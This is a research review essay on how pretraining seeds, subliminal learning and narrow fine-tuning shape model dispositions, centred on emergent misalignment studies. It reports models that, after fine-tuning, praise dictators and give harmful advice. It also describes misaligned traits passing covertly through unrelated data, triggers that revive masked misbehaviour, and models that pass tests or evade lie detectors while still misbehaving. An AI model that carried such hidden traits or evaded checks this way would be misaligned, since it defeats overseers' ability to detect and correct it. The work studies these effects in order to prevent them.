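Grokking is harder to look for in language-model pretraining, which seldom repeats data and has no fixed list of training questions. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that models made of many specialized subnetworks continue to reorganize after their training loss levels off, and that generalization occurs at different times for different groups of data. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that this work defined grokking by training loss alone, without held-out examples. The 2025 study also measured abilities after fine-tuning, so pretraining might not explain all of the change.

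Muckatira and colleagues instead used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". They separated pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the pretraining text from pairs whose key phrase didn't. Across five kinds of grammar, models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on the first group before the second. Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally showed similar results. In most runs, the lag was longer than random divisions of the same pairs would produce.

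This evidence is weaker than that from the arithmetic experiments. Phrases that appear in the text probably contain more common words, and the random divisions didn't control for that, so the first group may have been easier. The models also trained for only 2,000 steps, and the lag was hundreds of steps, far short of the thousandfold delay that Power and colleagues found. Language models may learn a phrase before they learn the rule behind it, but it is unclear whether initial scale or weight decay controls the delay.

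### What carries over to dispositions

These experiments all tested whether a network would extend its competence to unseen cases whose correct answers the researchers already knew. None of the networks changed its goal. A chatbot that aims at the truth and one that aims at approval both follow general rules without having to memorize their training cases, so the efficiency argument gives no reason to expect weight decay to favour honesty unless honesty requires smaller weights. It might if modelling each user's hopes takes extra circuitry, but a model that has already learned to predict people in pretraining may need very little.

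Two findings seem relevant to dispositions. First, a model can behave well in training while it is still changing internally, so test results from one checkpoint may not hold at a later one. Second, further training on a narrower set of good examples can damage a general solution, even if none of those examples contradicts it.

Reinforcement learning may also be less likely than classification to keep improving a model after it succeeds. Once every answer the model samples earns full reward, the expected policy gradient is zero, much as the gradient of squared error is zero at an exact fit. Any further change must come from something else, such as regularization or chance. Researchers could test this by training a model with rewards on tasks where truth and approval always agree, continuing well past full reward with different strengths of weight decay, and then checking how it behaves when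 the two conflict.

Weight decay has little time to act during fine-tuning. With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million, so 1,000 steps shrink them by 0.1%. In a run like that, the pretrained weights probably influence which solution the model reaches far more than weight decay does.

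## How the random seed of pretraining limits what fine-tuning can teach

If fine-tuning moves the pretrained weights only slightly, chance events in pretraining could affect everything a developer teaches afterwards. McCoy, Min and Linzen compared 100 copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained weights, so the differences between them came entirely from fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) and Sellam and colleagues (2022) found that the pretraining seed still matters after fine-tuning, but they didn't isolate the cause. Yang and Park looked for it in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) by pretraining the same small transformer 278 times.

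### A world of 5,175 cities

The training text describes 5,175 cities, each with a fixed position on a map. The models saw only seven kinds of geometric statement about the cities, not the positions themselves. For example, dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728 gives the distance between two cities. A model that infers the positions can predict such statements. Each model had six layers and trained for 656,000 steps. The runs differed only in initialization and data order.

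Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In every training example, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world. The test mixed the two groups and accepted answers within 10 degrees of the correct angle. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization, because models that had never seen the two groups together in pretraining scored as high as 0.20.

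The final pretraining losses of the 278 runs were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 runs passed the threshold, and only 15 reached 0.30. The usual checks, pretraining loss and accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind, would not have found those 15. The 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss included two of them, about as many as a random draw would. Median accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind was 0.89, and many runs that failed on mixed groups did as well on these examples as runs that succeeded.

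The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten seeds each, differences between the pretrained models accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores. How much each seed matters probably depends on the task, since the copies of BERT varied widely when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

Yang and Park also separated the two things a pretraining seed controls, initialization and data order. They took ten runs and pretrained a new model for each of the 90 pairings of one run's initialization with another's data order. The best run's initialization averaged 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initializations. The best new pairing scored 0.36, higher than the two runs it came from, which scored 0.30 and 0.25. A good result therefore seems to depend on the combination, so a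 developer couldn't simply reuse a lucky initialization. However, they pretrained only one model per pairing, so it is hard to separate a true interaction from noise.

### Supplying a better map

Yang and Park suspected that the runs differed in how well their internal representations captured the map. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the model's activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The improvement therefore came from the correct geometry, not just from a distinct marker for each city.

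The researchers next tested whether one model's own map could help another. They chose one of the three best runs as a teacher and two poor runs as recipients. The recipients continued pretraining on ordinary statements with an added loss,

‖h₅ − h₅(teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the pattern of activations after the fifth layer. This loss stayed on during fine-tuning. For comparison, the researchers trained the same recipients to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token on the same text, which is behavioural training. The table shows accuracy on mixed groups, including for a third recipient that had never seen the two groups together in pretraining.

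| Treatment | Poor run A | Poor run B | Groups kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's layer-5 activations | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying outputs brought the recipients' predictions closer to the teacher's. The KL divergence fell by more than half, and the share of positions where both models ranked the same token first rose from 81% to 83% or 84% in the two poor runs. But accuracy stayed at about 0.1 even with five times the weight on this loss. Two networks can apparently predict the same statements from different internal maps, and the difference shows only when a new task depends on it.

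The copied map wasn't stable, though. When the researchers stopped using the teacher's activations as a target during fine-tuning, one recipient reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Even with the full procedure, the recipients stayed well below the 0.90 possible with true coordinates.

### Two groups that never met

The third recipient gives the most direct evidence about the order of the data. No statement in its pretraining text linked a city in the Americas with a city elsewhere. Models trained this way formed two separate maps, with little to determine how they fit together, and none of 30 runs passed the threshold after fine-tuning.

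Yang and Park then added the missing links after pretraining by training such models on all seven original kinds of statement with cities from both groups. None of 25 runs passed the threshold. Copying activations from a teacher that had seen mixed statements in pretraining raised accuracy to 0.32, even though the fine-tuning examples still never mixed the groups.

Information that would have shaped a shared map during pretraining had little effect when it came later, much as the two-weight model ended with different weights when its training stages were swapped. A defender of broad training could argue that fine-tuning was far shorter than pretraining, and that a longer second stage might have joined the maps. Yang and Park don't claim to have ruled this out.

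### Learning without redrawing the map

Models with poor maps still learned the familiar examples, and Yang and Park think they did so by reshaping their representations to fit those examples. The new task doesn't require this, since the cities' locations haven't changed. In support of this explanation, they found that runs whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse, with a correlation of −0.40.

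They therefore repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the layer-5 activations, measured against a copy of the model that they updated periodically. Models with poor maps could no longer fit even the familiar examples well, and accuracy on those examples now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. A run that generalized had higher accuracy on them than one that didn't about 95% of the time, so a developer could use this accuracy to spot most of the poor models without any mixed examples, although the penalty didn't repair them.

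### The same test in Pythia

Pythia is a public family of language models that includes ten pretraining runs with different random seeds at each of several sizes. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested whether each model could name the country a person lives in, using 160 people for whom it had seen the two facts only separately. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten runs with 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten with 410 million.

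The weakest of the smaller models scored 0.222. Penalizing drift from its own tenth-layer activations, as a control, raised this to 0.256, and copying a strong run's activations at that layer raised it to 0.403. In the larger models, copying activations beat the same kind of drift penalty in 22 of 24 settings that used deep layers. Copying outputs again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though student and teacher then agreed on 92% to 96% of next tokens.

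The method needed careful adjustment. Copying from early layers didn't help. A first search on the larger models used shallower layers and a stronger copying loss, and every setting failed. The spread between seeds was no narrower in the larger models, but two small model sizes can't establish a trend. Yang and Park couldn't identify which property of a representation makes it good, so a developer can't yet aim for that property directly.

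### When unrelated outputs pass on a trait

Copying outputs failed between models from different seeds, but it can work very well between models with the same pretrained weights, even when the outputs seem unrelated to what the student learns. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a student on the lists, and the student began to name owls as its favourite animal.

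Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student of an ordinary teacher chose them in 2.9%, and a student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

Abilities can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned to count letters improved the counting of a student with the same base model, but a student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%). Direct training raised the second student's score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the task.

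A tiny network shows why initialization matters. It has one adjustable weight, v, which starts at 0, and two outputs. The trait output is av and the unrelated output is bv, where a and b are random numbers fixed at initialization. If a teacher has a = 1 and b = 1, training it to produce a trait output of 1 moves v to 1, so its unrelated output also becomes 1. Training a student with the same a and b to match only the unrelated output also moves v to 1, and the student acquires the whole trait. If the student instead has a = 1 and b = −1, matching that output moves v to −1, so its trait output becomes −1. Across many students whose a and b have random signs, the average transfer is zero.

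The same reasoning works for larger networks if the steps are small. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and L a loss that is low when a model has the trait. One step of training changes the teacher's weights by Δ = −η∇L(θ₀). On an unrelated input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J lists how fast each output changes with each weight. The student also starts at θ₀ and minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a step size of ε, its first step is

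s = εJᵀJΔ.

To first order, this step changes the student's own trait loss by

∇L(θ₀)·s = −(ε/η)‖JΔ‖².

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step moves it towards the trait, unless the unrelated outputs don't reflect the teacher's change at all. If the student starts from different weights, its J and trait gradient differ from the teacher's, so the two factors no longer combine into a square. The first step can then move the student towards the trait or away from it.

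This argument covers only the first step of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) makes the same point about Cloud and colleagues' original theorem, which applies only to weights near the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that its training ignored. The student learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly on average.

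On 78% of steps, the student's update also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 0 means no alignment and 1 means full alignment. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from every update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues found that accuracy was 75% when teacher and student shared an initialization and 9.5% when they didn't.

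In language models, the shared starting point includes everything pretraining has built. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like adding a fixed direction to its activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed over half of the trait. Other models represent the same concept in other directions, so training on the same numbers may not teach them the same thing. Shared accidental features of the weights also seem to help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened transfer.

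### How much teacher and student must share

Tang, Anand and Paulo later showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary for subliminal learning. They trained Pythia students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and controls on numbers from teachers without one. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students.

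| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initialization but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not initialization | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, including between models of different sizes and architectures, but it was usually far weaker than within one model. Transfer was much weaker when models shared only their random starting weights than when they shared the finished model. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing the initialization produced no more transfer than sharing the pretraining text. Tang and colleagues also repeated Pythia's pretraining with the original initialization and data order but on different hardware. Transfer between the repeat and the original was only about as strong as between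 models with different data orders. Small numerical differences during pretraining may therefore be enough to weaken transfer between two models.

Preferences passed between different models more easily when the student was trained to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities, not just its numbers, and pairs that shared a base had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include the chance of the animal's name, even where the text never mentions an animal. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss in one version, almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one disappeared. This kind of transfer relies on words that mean the same to both models, so it doesn't contradict the gradient argument.

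The training procedure also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which restricts the weight change to a low-rank matrix, but Tang and colleagues also produced it while updating every weight. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader explanation. Its least restricted LoRA students, trained on 10,000 lists of numbers, barely acquired a teacher's love of cats, but adding a penalty on the size of the weight changes made the same kind of student acquire it strongly.

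The lists were identical in both cases, so regularization determined whether the student picked up a preference not mentioned in the data. Feng and colleagues suggest that the regularization penalties favour simpler solutions, and that these express the teacher's preference more strongly. Developers might instead expect the penalties to prevent such side effects, because they keep a model close to its starting point.

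### From maps to motives

The city and Pythia experiments tested whether models could work out correct answers, so they don't show that the pretraining seed affects a model's motives. A chatbot that flatters its users may represent the truth accurately and still not report it, so inaccurate representations aren't an obvious explanation for dishonesty. The models in these experiments were also tiny by current standards, and larger models trained on more varied text might develop representations that differ less between seeds.

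Subliminal learning comes closer, because a favourite animal is a disposition, though a trivial one. More serious dispositions can also transfer. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give harmful responses, then used them to teach student models on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned, even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token they had chosen. But every student started from the same original weights as its teacher, so the experiment can't show whether identical training would produce different dispositions in models with different pretraining seeds.

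Researchers could test this directly by giving the same honesty training to many models that differ only in their pretraining seed. They could start inexpensively with the public Pythia runs, using invented facts simple enough for small models. They would first need to check that the models' initializations differ, because Tang and colleagues discovered that three released Pythia models, supposedly with different initializations, had all trained from the original model's initial weights.

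As in the weight-decay experiment suggested earlier, the true answer would also be the one the user prefers during training, and the two would conflict in the test. The experiment should first check that each model gives the true answer when the user has expressed no preference, so that a wrong answer in the test reflects flattery rather than ignorance. Fine-tuning each model with several seeds would show how much of the variation comes from pretraining. It would also be worth running a version with rewards instead of examples, because reward can amplify small initial differences.

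If the pretraining seed explained most of the variation in flattery, as it did for accuracy in the city world, identical training would be producing different dispositions by chance. The researchers could then add more and more training cases where truth and approval conflict. If a modest number made every model honest, including in kinds of conflict absent from training, developers could correct an unlucky seed with better data. If some models still flattered users in new situations, the researchers could next copy an honest model's activations into them, and separately its answers, to test whether the difference lies in representations that training on outputs does not change.

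## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour everywhere

Subliminal learning passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. In emergent misalignment, the data do contain bad behaviour, but only of one narrow kind, and a model fine-tuned on them also misbehaves on subjects the data don't cover. The training signal covers only the narrow task, so it can't by itself explain the misbehaviour elsewhere.

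### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned chatbots on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the chatbots then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excluded gibberish. By this standard, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to a broader set of 48.

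Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code, but changed the requests to explain that the code was for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Both groups of models learned to write flawed code, so learning to do that can't be the whole cause.

### Evidence about the author, or a side effect

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. One, the inference account, treats training data as evidence about who is speaking. Pretraining text comes from many authors, and people who are reckless about one thing are often reckless about others, so a model predicts text better if it represents what kind of author wrote it. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is careful, and a reckless author is ten times as likely as a careful one to supply flawed code without a warning. Two such examples bring the odds to about even. If the request mentions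 a security course, both kinds of author are about equally likely to supply the code, so the odds barely change. Gradient descent could have a similar effect, without doing this calculation explicitly, by strengthening whatever represents a reckless author.

According to the accumulation account, narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour outside the training task as a by-product of optimization. For example, some weights that help a model produce flawed code also affect its medical advice. Gradient descent changes these weights to fit the code, and no training example penalizes the damage to the advice.

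The security-course control supports the inference account because it changes what the code implies about its author without changing the code. A defender of the accumulation account could reply that a different request also produces a different gradient.

### A persona that predates the harmful training

Nadaf tested whether the spread depends on something already in the model by looking for a representation of recklessness in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Alibaba, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each of many responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. These differences gave a few persona directions for each of four subjects,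 including code and sports. Each subject's directions span a subspace of four dimensions out of 5,120. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

Removing a direction from an activation means subtracting the part that lies along it. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5, 10), the part along the direction has length 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component in that direction. Nadaf did this at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice, and also added the subspace to the original model as it answered.

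| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the original model | up to 45.4%, rising with strength | none with a random vector |
| Remove the subspace from weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% with unfiltered gradients |

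At least 98% of the answers were still coherent at the strength that produced 45.4%. This is strong evidence that bad advice spreads through a structure the model had before fine-tuning.

The intervention on weight gradients stopped two groups of matrices from changing in the direction of the subspace, but the activations still moved that way, which looks odd beside the other results. The existing weights can already write to the subspace, so training may only need to change their inputs. The two kinds of experiment are also harder to compare directly because they trained different sets of matrices.

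Removing the subspace after training was much less effective. It eliminated 36% of the misalignment when done while the finished model generated its answers. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the finished model's weights, and all of them failed. After one of these edits, about 97% of the structure had re-formed inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

#### What the intervention cost

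The model that lost its persona subspace during fine-tuning also failed to learn to give the bad advice, and its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. That score comes from the same alignment judgements as the main result, so anything that made all the answers benign would have lowered it. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to portray a bad character at all. This method wouldn't let a developer teach a model a narrow task without the side effects.

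The subspace also overlaps with a direction that tracks the model's usual assistant character, so removing the subspace might have disrupted that character instead. Nadaf repeated the experiment after excluding the overlap and still found no misaligned answers.

#### Which account the evidence supports

Nadaf favours the inference account, but the evidence for that conclusion is weaker. In this model, judged answers didn't reproduce the original contrast. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with an educational purpose.

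A more sensitive measurement did find a difference. It estimated how much the first training step would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The step on insecure code raised it more than the step on educational code for 69% of 75 groups of questions. However, the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared, and a step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed even more strongly towards misaligned answers. Most of this early movement therefore has nothing to do with a harmful author, which is what the accumulation account would predict.

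The removal experiment shows which direction the misbehaviour spreads through, but it doesn't show why training strengthens that direction either. If a pre-existing direction both helps the model give bad advice and affects its other answers, gradient descent could strengthen it as a side effect, and removing it would still prevent the spread.

### One evil character or a family of habits

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts that left room for a harmful answer and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the closer prompts drew worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern, and neither did models that were only instructed to be evil. This is evidence against the idea that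 fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil character, because such a model should misbehave about equally wherever it had the chance.

The correlation is less precise than it looks because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. For three of the four datasets, all except insecure code, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data. Open-ended prompts give a model more room to misbehave, so the two effects are hard to separate in those datasets.

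The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. If only the author's character mattered, the same bad opinions should have had about the same effect in either format. Askin and colleagues similarly found that misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data, such as tutoring, than to prompts on the same topic, such as medicine.

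The form of the training data can also matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses caused emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on human-written documents with the same content did not reliably do so. They could also induce misalignment in up to 62% of answers by strengthening single internal features, some related to sarcasm or deception, and could nearly eliminate it in misaligned models.

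These findings fit together if models have several overlapping persona directions. Li and colleagues tested a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered that rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Developers who find one bad direction therefore can't assume that removing it will help a model that was trained differently.

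### The same data with two update methods

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using two methods that differ in how they can alter the weights. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds a trained product BA to it, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 26.2 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 32 adjusts about 328,000.

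After fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA, 3.4% of the instruction-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The difference held across four random seeds and also appeared in the base model, which had no assistant training. The two methods moved the activations in opposite ways along the persona direction.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Cosine between the change in activations and the persona direction |
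|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The LoRA figures in the table come from single runs, so the rank 32 figure differs from the 3.4% above. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona direction even when the code was secure, so that movement isn't a response to harmful data. The model moved towards the persona only when it was trained with LoRA on insecure code.

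The comparison may be flawed because fully fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions with code, in which a judge can find little misalignment. In a related model, Drake and Eberstadt used step-by-step reasoning to raise the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%. Misalignment stayed at or below 1.8%, though each test included only about 100 to 130 answers.

### Distance and capacity

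Low rank could favour a broad change because a low-rank update can change a layer's output in only a few directions. At rank 1, the added matrix is a column b times a row a, so it changes the layer's output for an input x by b(a·x). Every input therefore moves the output along the same vector b, and only the amount varies. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), the input (3, 1) adds (0, 6) and the input (1, 5) adds (0, 2). An update this restricted can't add much computation specific to flawed code, so it works best when it uses a direction that already has useful effects throughout the model.

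Drake and Eberstadt offer a similar explanation based on distance and capacity. Insecure code is far from the model's broadly misaligned behaviour, so a high-capacity method can teach the model to write it separately, while a low-capacity method instead strengthens the existing persona because that is an easy way to reduce the loss. Bad medical advice is much closer to the misaligned behaviour, so learning it makes the model broadly misaligned even with full fine-tuning.

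They tested part of this by pushing the model's activations along the persona direction and measuring how steeply the training loss changed. Before fine-tuning, pushing towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code (slope −0.52), while pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, which means much of the benefit isn't specific to harmful data. They then repeated the measurement after full fine-tuning on four datasets.

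| Training data | Rated harmfulness of the text (0 to 100) | Size of the slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

The four datasets fall in the right order when ranked by slope, but not when ranked by the harmfulness of their text. This result is promising, but four datasets with mostly one run each are too few to test the idea properly.

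The account's main weakness is that nobody has measured the distance it depends on. Drake and Eberstadt found that their geometric measure hardly distinguished code from medical advice. To explain an earlier report that full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o, they suggest that code may be nearer to misalignment in that model. If the distance can differ for every model and researchers infer it only after training, the account can fit almost any result. A measurement before training, like the one Li and colleagues made between prompts and data, would make the account easier to refute.

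*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in four other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As the LoRA rank rose from 4 to 16 to 128, average misalignment across three datasets rose from 7% to 23% to 29%. On two datasets of harmful advice and misinformation, full fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of 17% to 37% and moved the activations in nearly the same direction as LoRA did.

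Under the distance account, full fine-tuning can cause misalignment with data like these, but the account doesn't explain why misalignment should worsen at higher ranks. Models trained at higher ranks may have learned the harmful data more thoroughly. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, Drake and Eberstadt found no peak at low rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. The advantage of full fine-tuning on insecure code is therefore well established for one model but doubtful as a general rule.

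### When steering away backfires

Pushing the activations away from the persona during training, an obvious remedy, can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, with an increase in all three random seeds. Pushing in random directions left the rate unchanged or lowered it.

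A model with one parameter shows how this could happen. Let w be the amount of persona that the weights supply and c the amount present in the activations, and suppose the training loss is ½(c − 1)², which is lowest at c = 1. In ordinary training c = w, so w moves from 0 to 1. If the developer subtracts 1 from the activations throughout training, then c = w − 1, and w moves to 2 instead. Once the subtraction stops, the model has twice as much of the persona as ordinary training would have given it. If the developer adds 1 during training, c starts at 1 and w stays at 0. Chen and colleagues proposed this last method in 2025 to prevent unwanted traits.

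Removing the direction entirely, as Nadaf did, fixes c at 0 whatever the weights contribute. The gradient on w is therefore zero, so the weights never learn to compensate. The loss stays at ½, which corresponds to a model that fails to learn the bad advice. This could explain why removal worked on bad advice while steering away from the persona made things worse, though the two experiments also used different model sizes and training methods. Drake and Eberstadt take their result as a warning against removing persona directions when the data are openly harmful, but they tested steering rather than removal on such data.

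### Different schedules, similar models

Perhaps a well-aligned solution exists for the same harmful data, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for one by changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size during training. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, with schedules in which the step size fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

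Some gaps in such pairs reached 16 points out of 100 with only 24 test questions, but the largest was 1.5 points with 320 questions, so the earlier gaps were probably noise. Runs that fitted the financial advice better were generally more misaligned. Changing the step size seems to affect how far a model moves towards misalignment but not whether it finds another solution. The search covered only one dataset and only LoRA, so it doesn't rule out that some other change would lead to a better solution.

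Zhang and colleagues also found that the activations each test question produced in the original models, before the harmful fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores afterwards. This held for both the pretrained model and the instruction-tuned one. The original model therefore helps to determine which questions bring out bad answers, though this kind of prediction doesn't identify the cause.

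### A remedy in the data

Inoculation prompting, which developers can use when tests are faulty, also changes what harmful data imply. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that requests or justifies the bad behaviour, then removes it when the model goes into use. The security-course control works similarly. On the inference account, the instruction gives even a careful author a reason to write flawed code.

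Drake and Eberstadt presented their insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had requested. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero in the instruction-tuned model, and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. The instruction-tuned model also wrote insecure code less often when the instruction was absent (10% compared with 28%).

Gautam and colleagues explain that inoculation prompting ties the trait to the training prompt, and that restoring or paraphrasing that prompt can bring back the broad misalignment. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that most strongly revive the behaviour produce activations most like those from training. Similarity in wording is a weaker predictor, so a developer can't find every trigger by searching for similar phrases.

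*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a version of inoculation that uses an invented word during midtraining. Even prompts that negated the instruction often brought back misaligned answers. So inoculation seems to mask a disposition, as consistency training did, by limiting where it appears.

Adding good data has a similar strength and weakness. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples of almost any one task, in almost any one subject, nearly eliminated its misalignment across a broad test. This is encouraging for behavioural training, but Dubiński and colleagues showed in 2026 that models can pass standard tests after such training and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the harmful data.

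### A remedy in the activations

Concept ablation removes chosen directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning, but not when the finished model runs. Nadaf's removal experiment is one version. Casademunt and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, using directions found with interpretability tools. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model.

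With just one persona direction removed, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was removed. The model still learned most of the narrow behaviour, writing insecure code in 8.0% of cases compared with 10.4%. This was a single run, but it suggests that removing persona directions interferes less with learning a task when the model has another way to learn it. That seems to be true of insecure code, while bad advice may be too close to the persona itself.

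Penalizing unwanted directions or features has been less reliable than removing them. Nadaf cites two attempts. In one, the model learned other directions that represented the same trait, and in the other, the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Training against a lie detector carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest.

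Concept ablation gives more support to the argument for acting on a model's internals than activation consistency training does. Two models can train on identical examples and end up with very different dispositions because one of them couldn't use a particular direction in its activations while it learned. However, the developer has to find the right direction first, and where the effect was largest, the model also lost the behaviour it was trained to learn.

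### How much each factor explains

No experiment has varied the data, the prior model and the update method together, so nobody can say what share of emergent misalignment each one causes. Separate comparisons of these factors do suggest which one matters most for each question.

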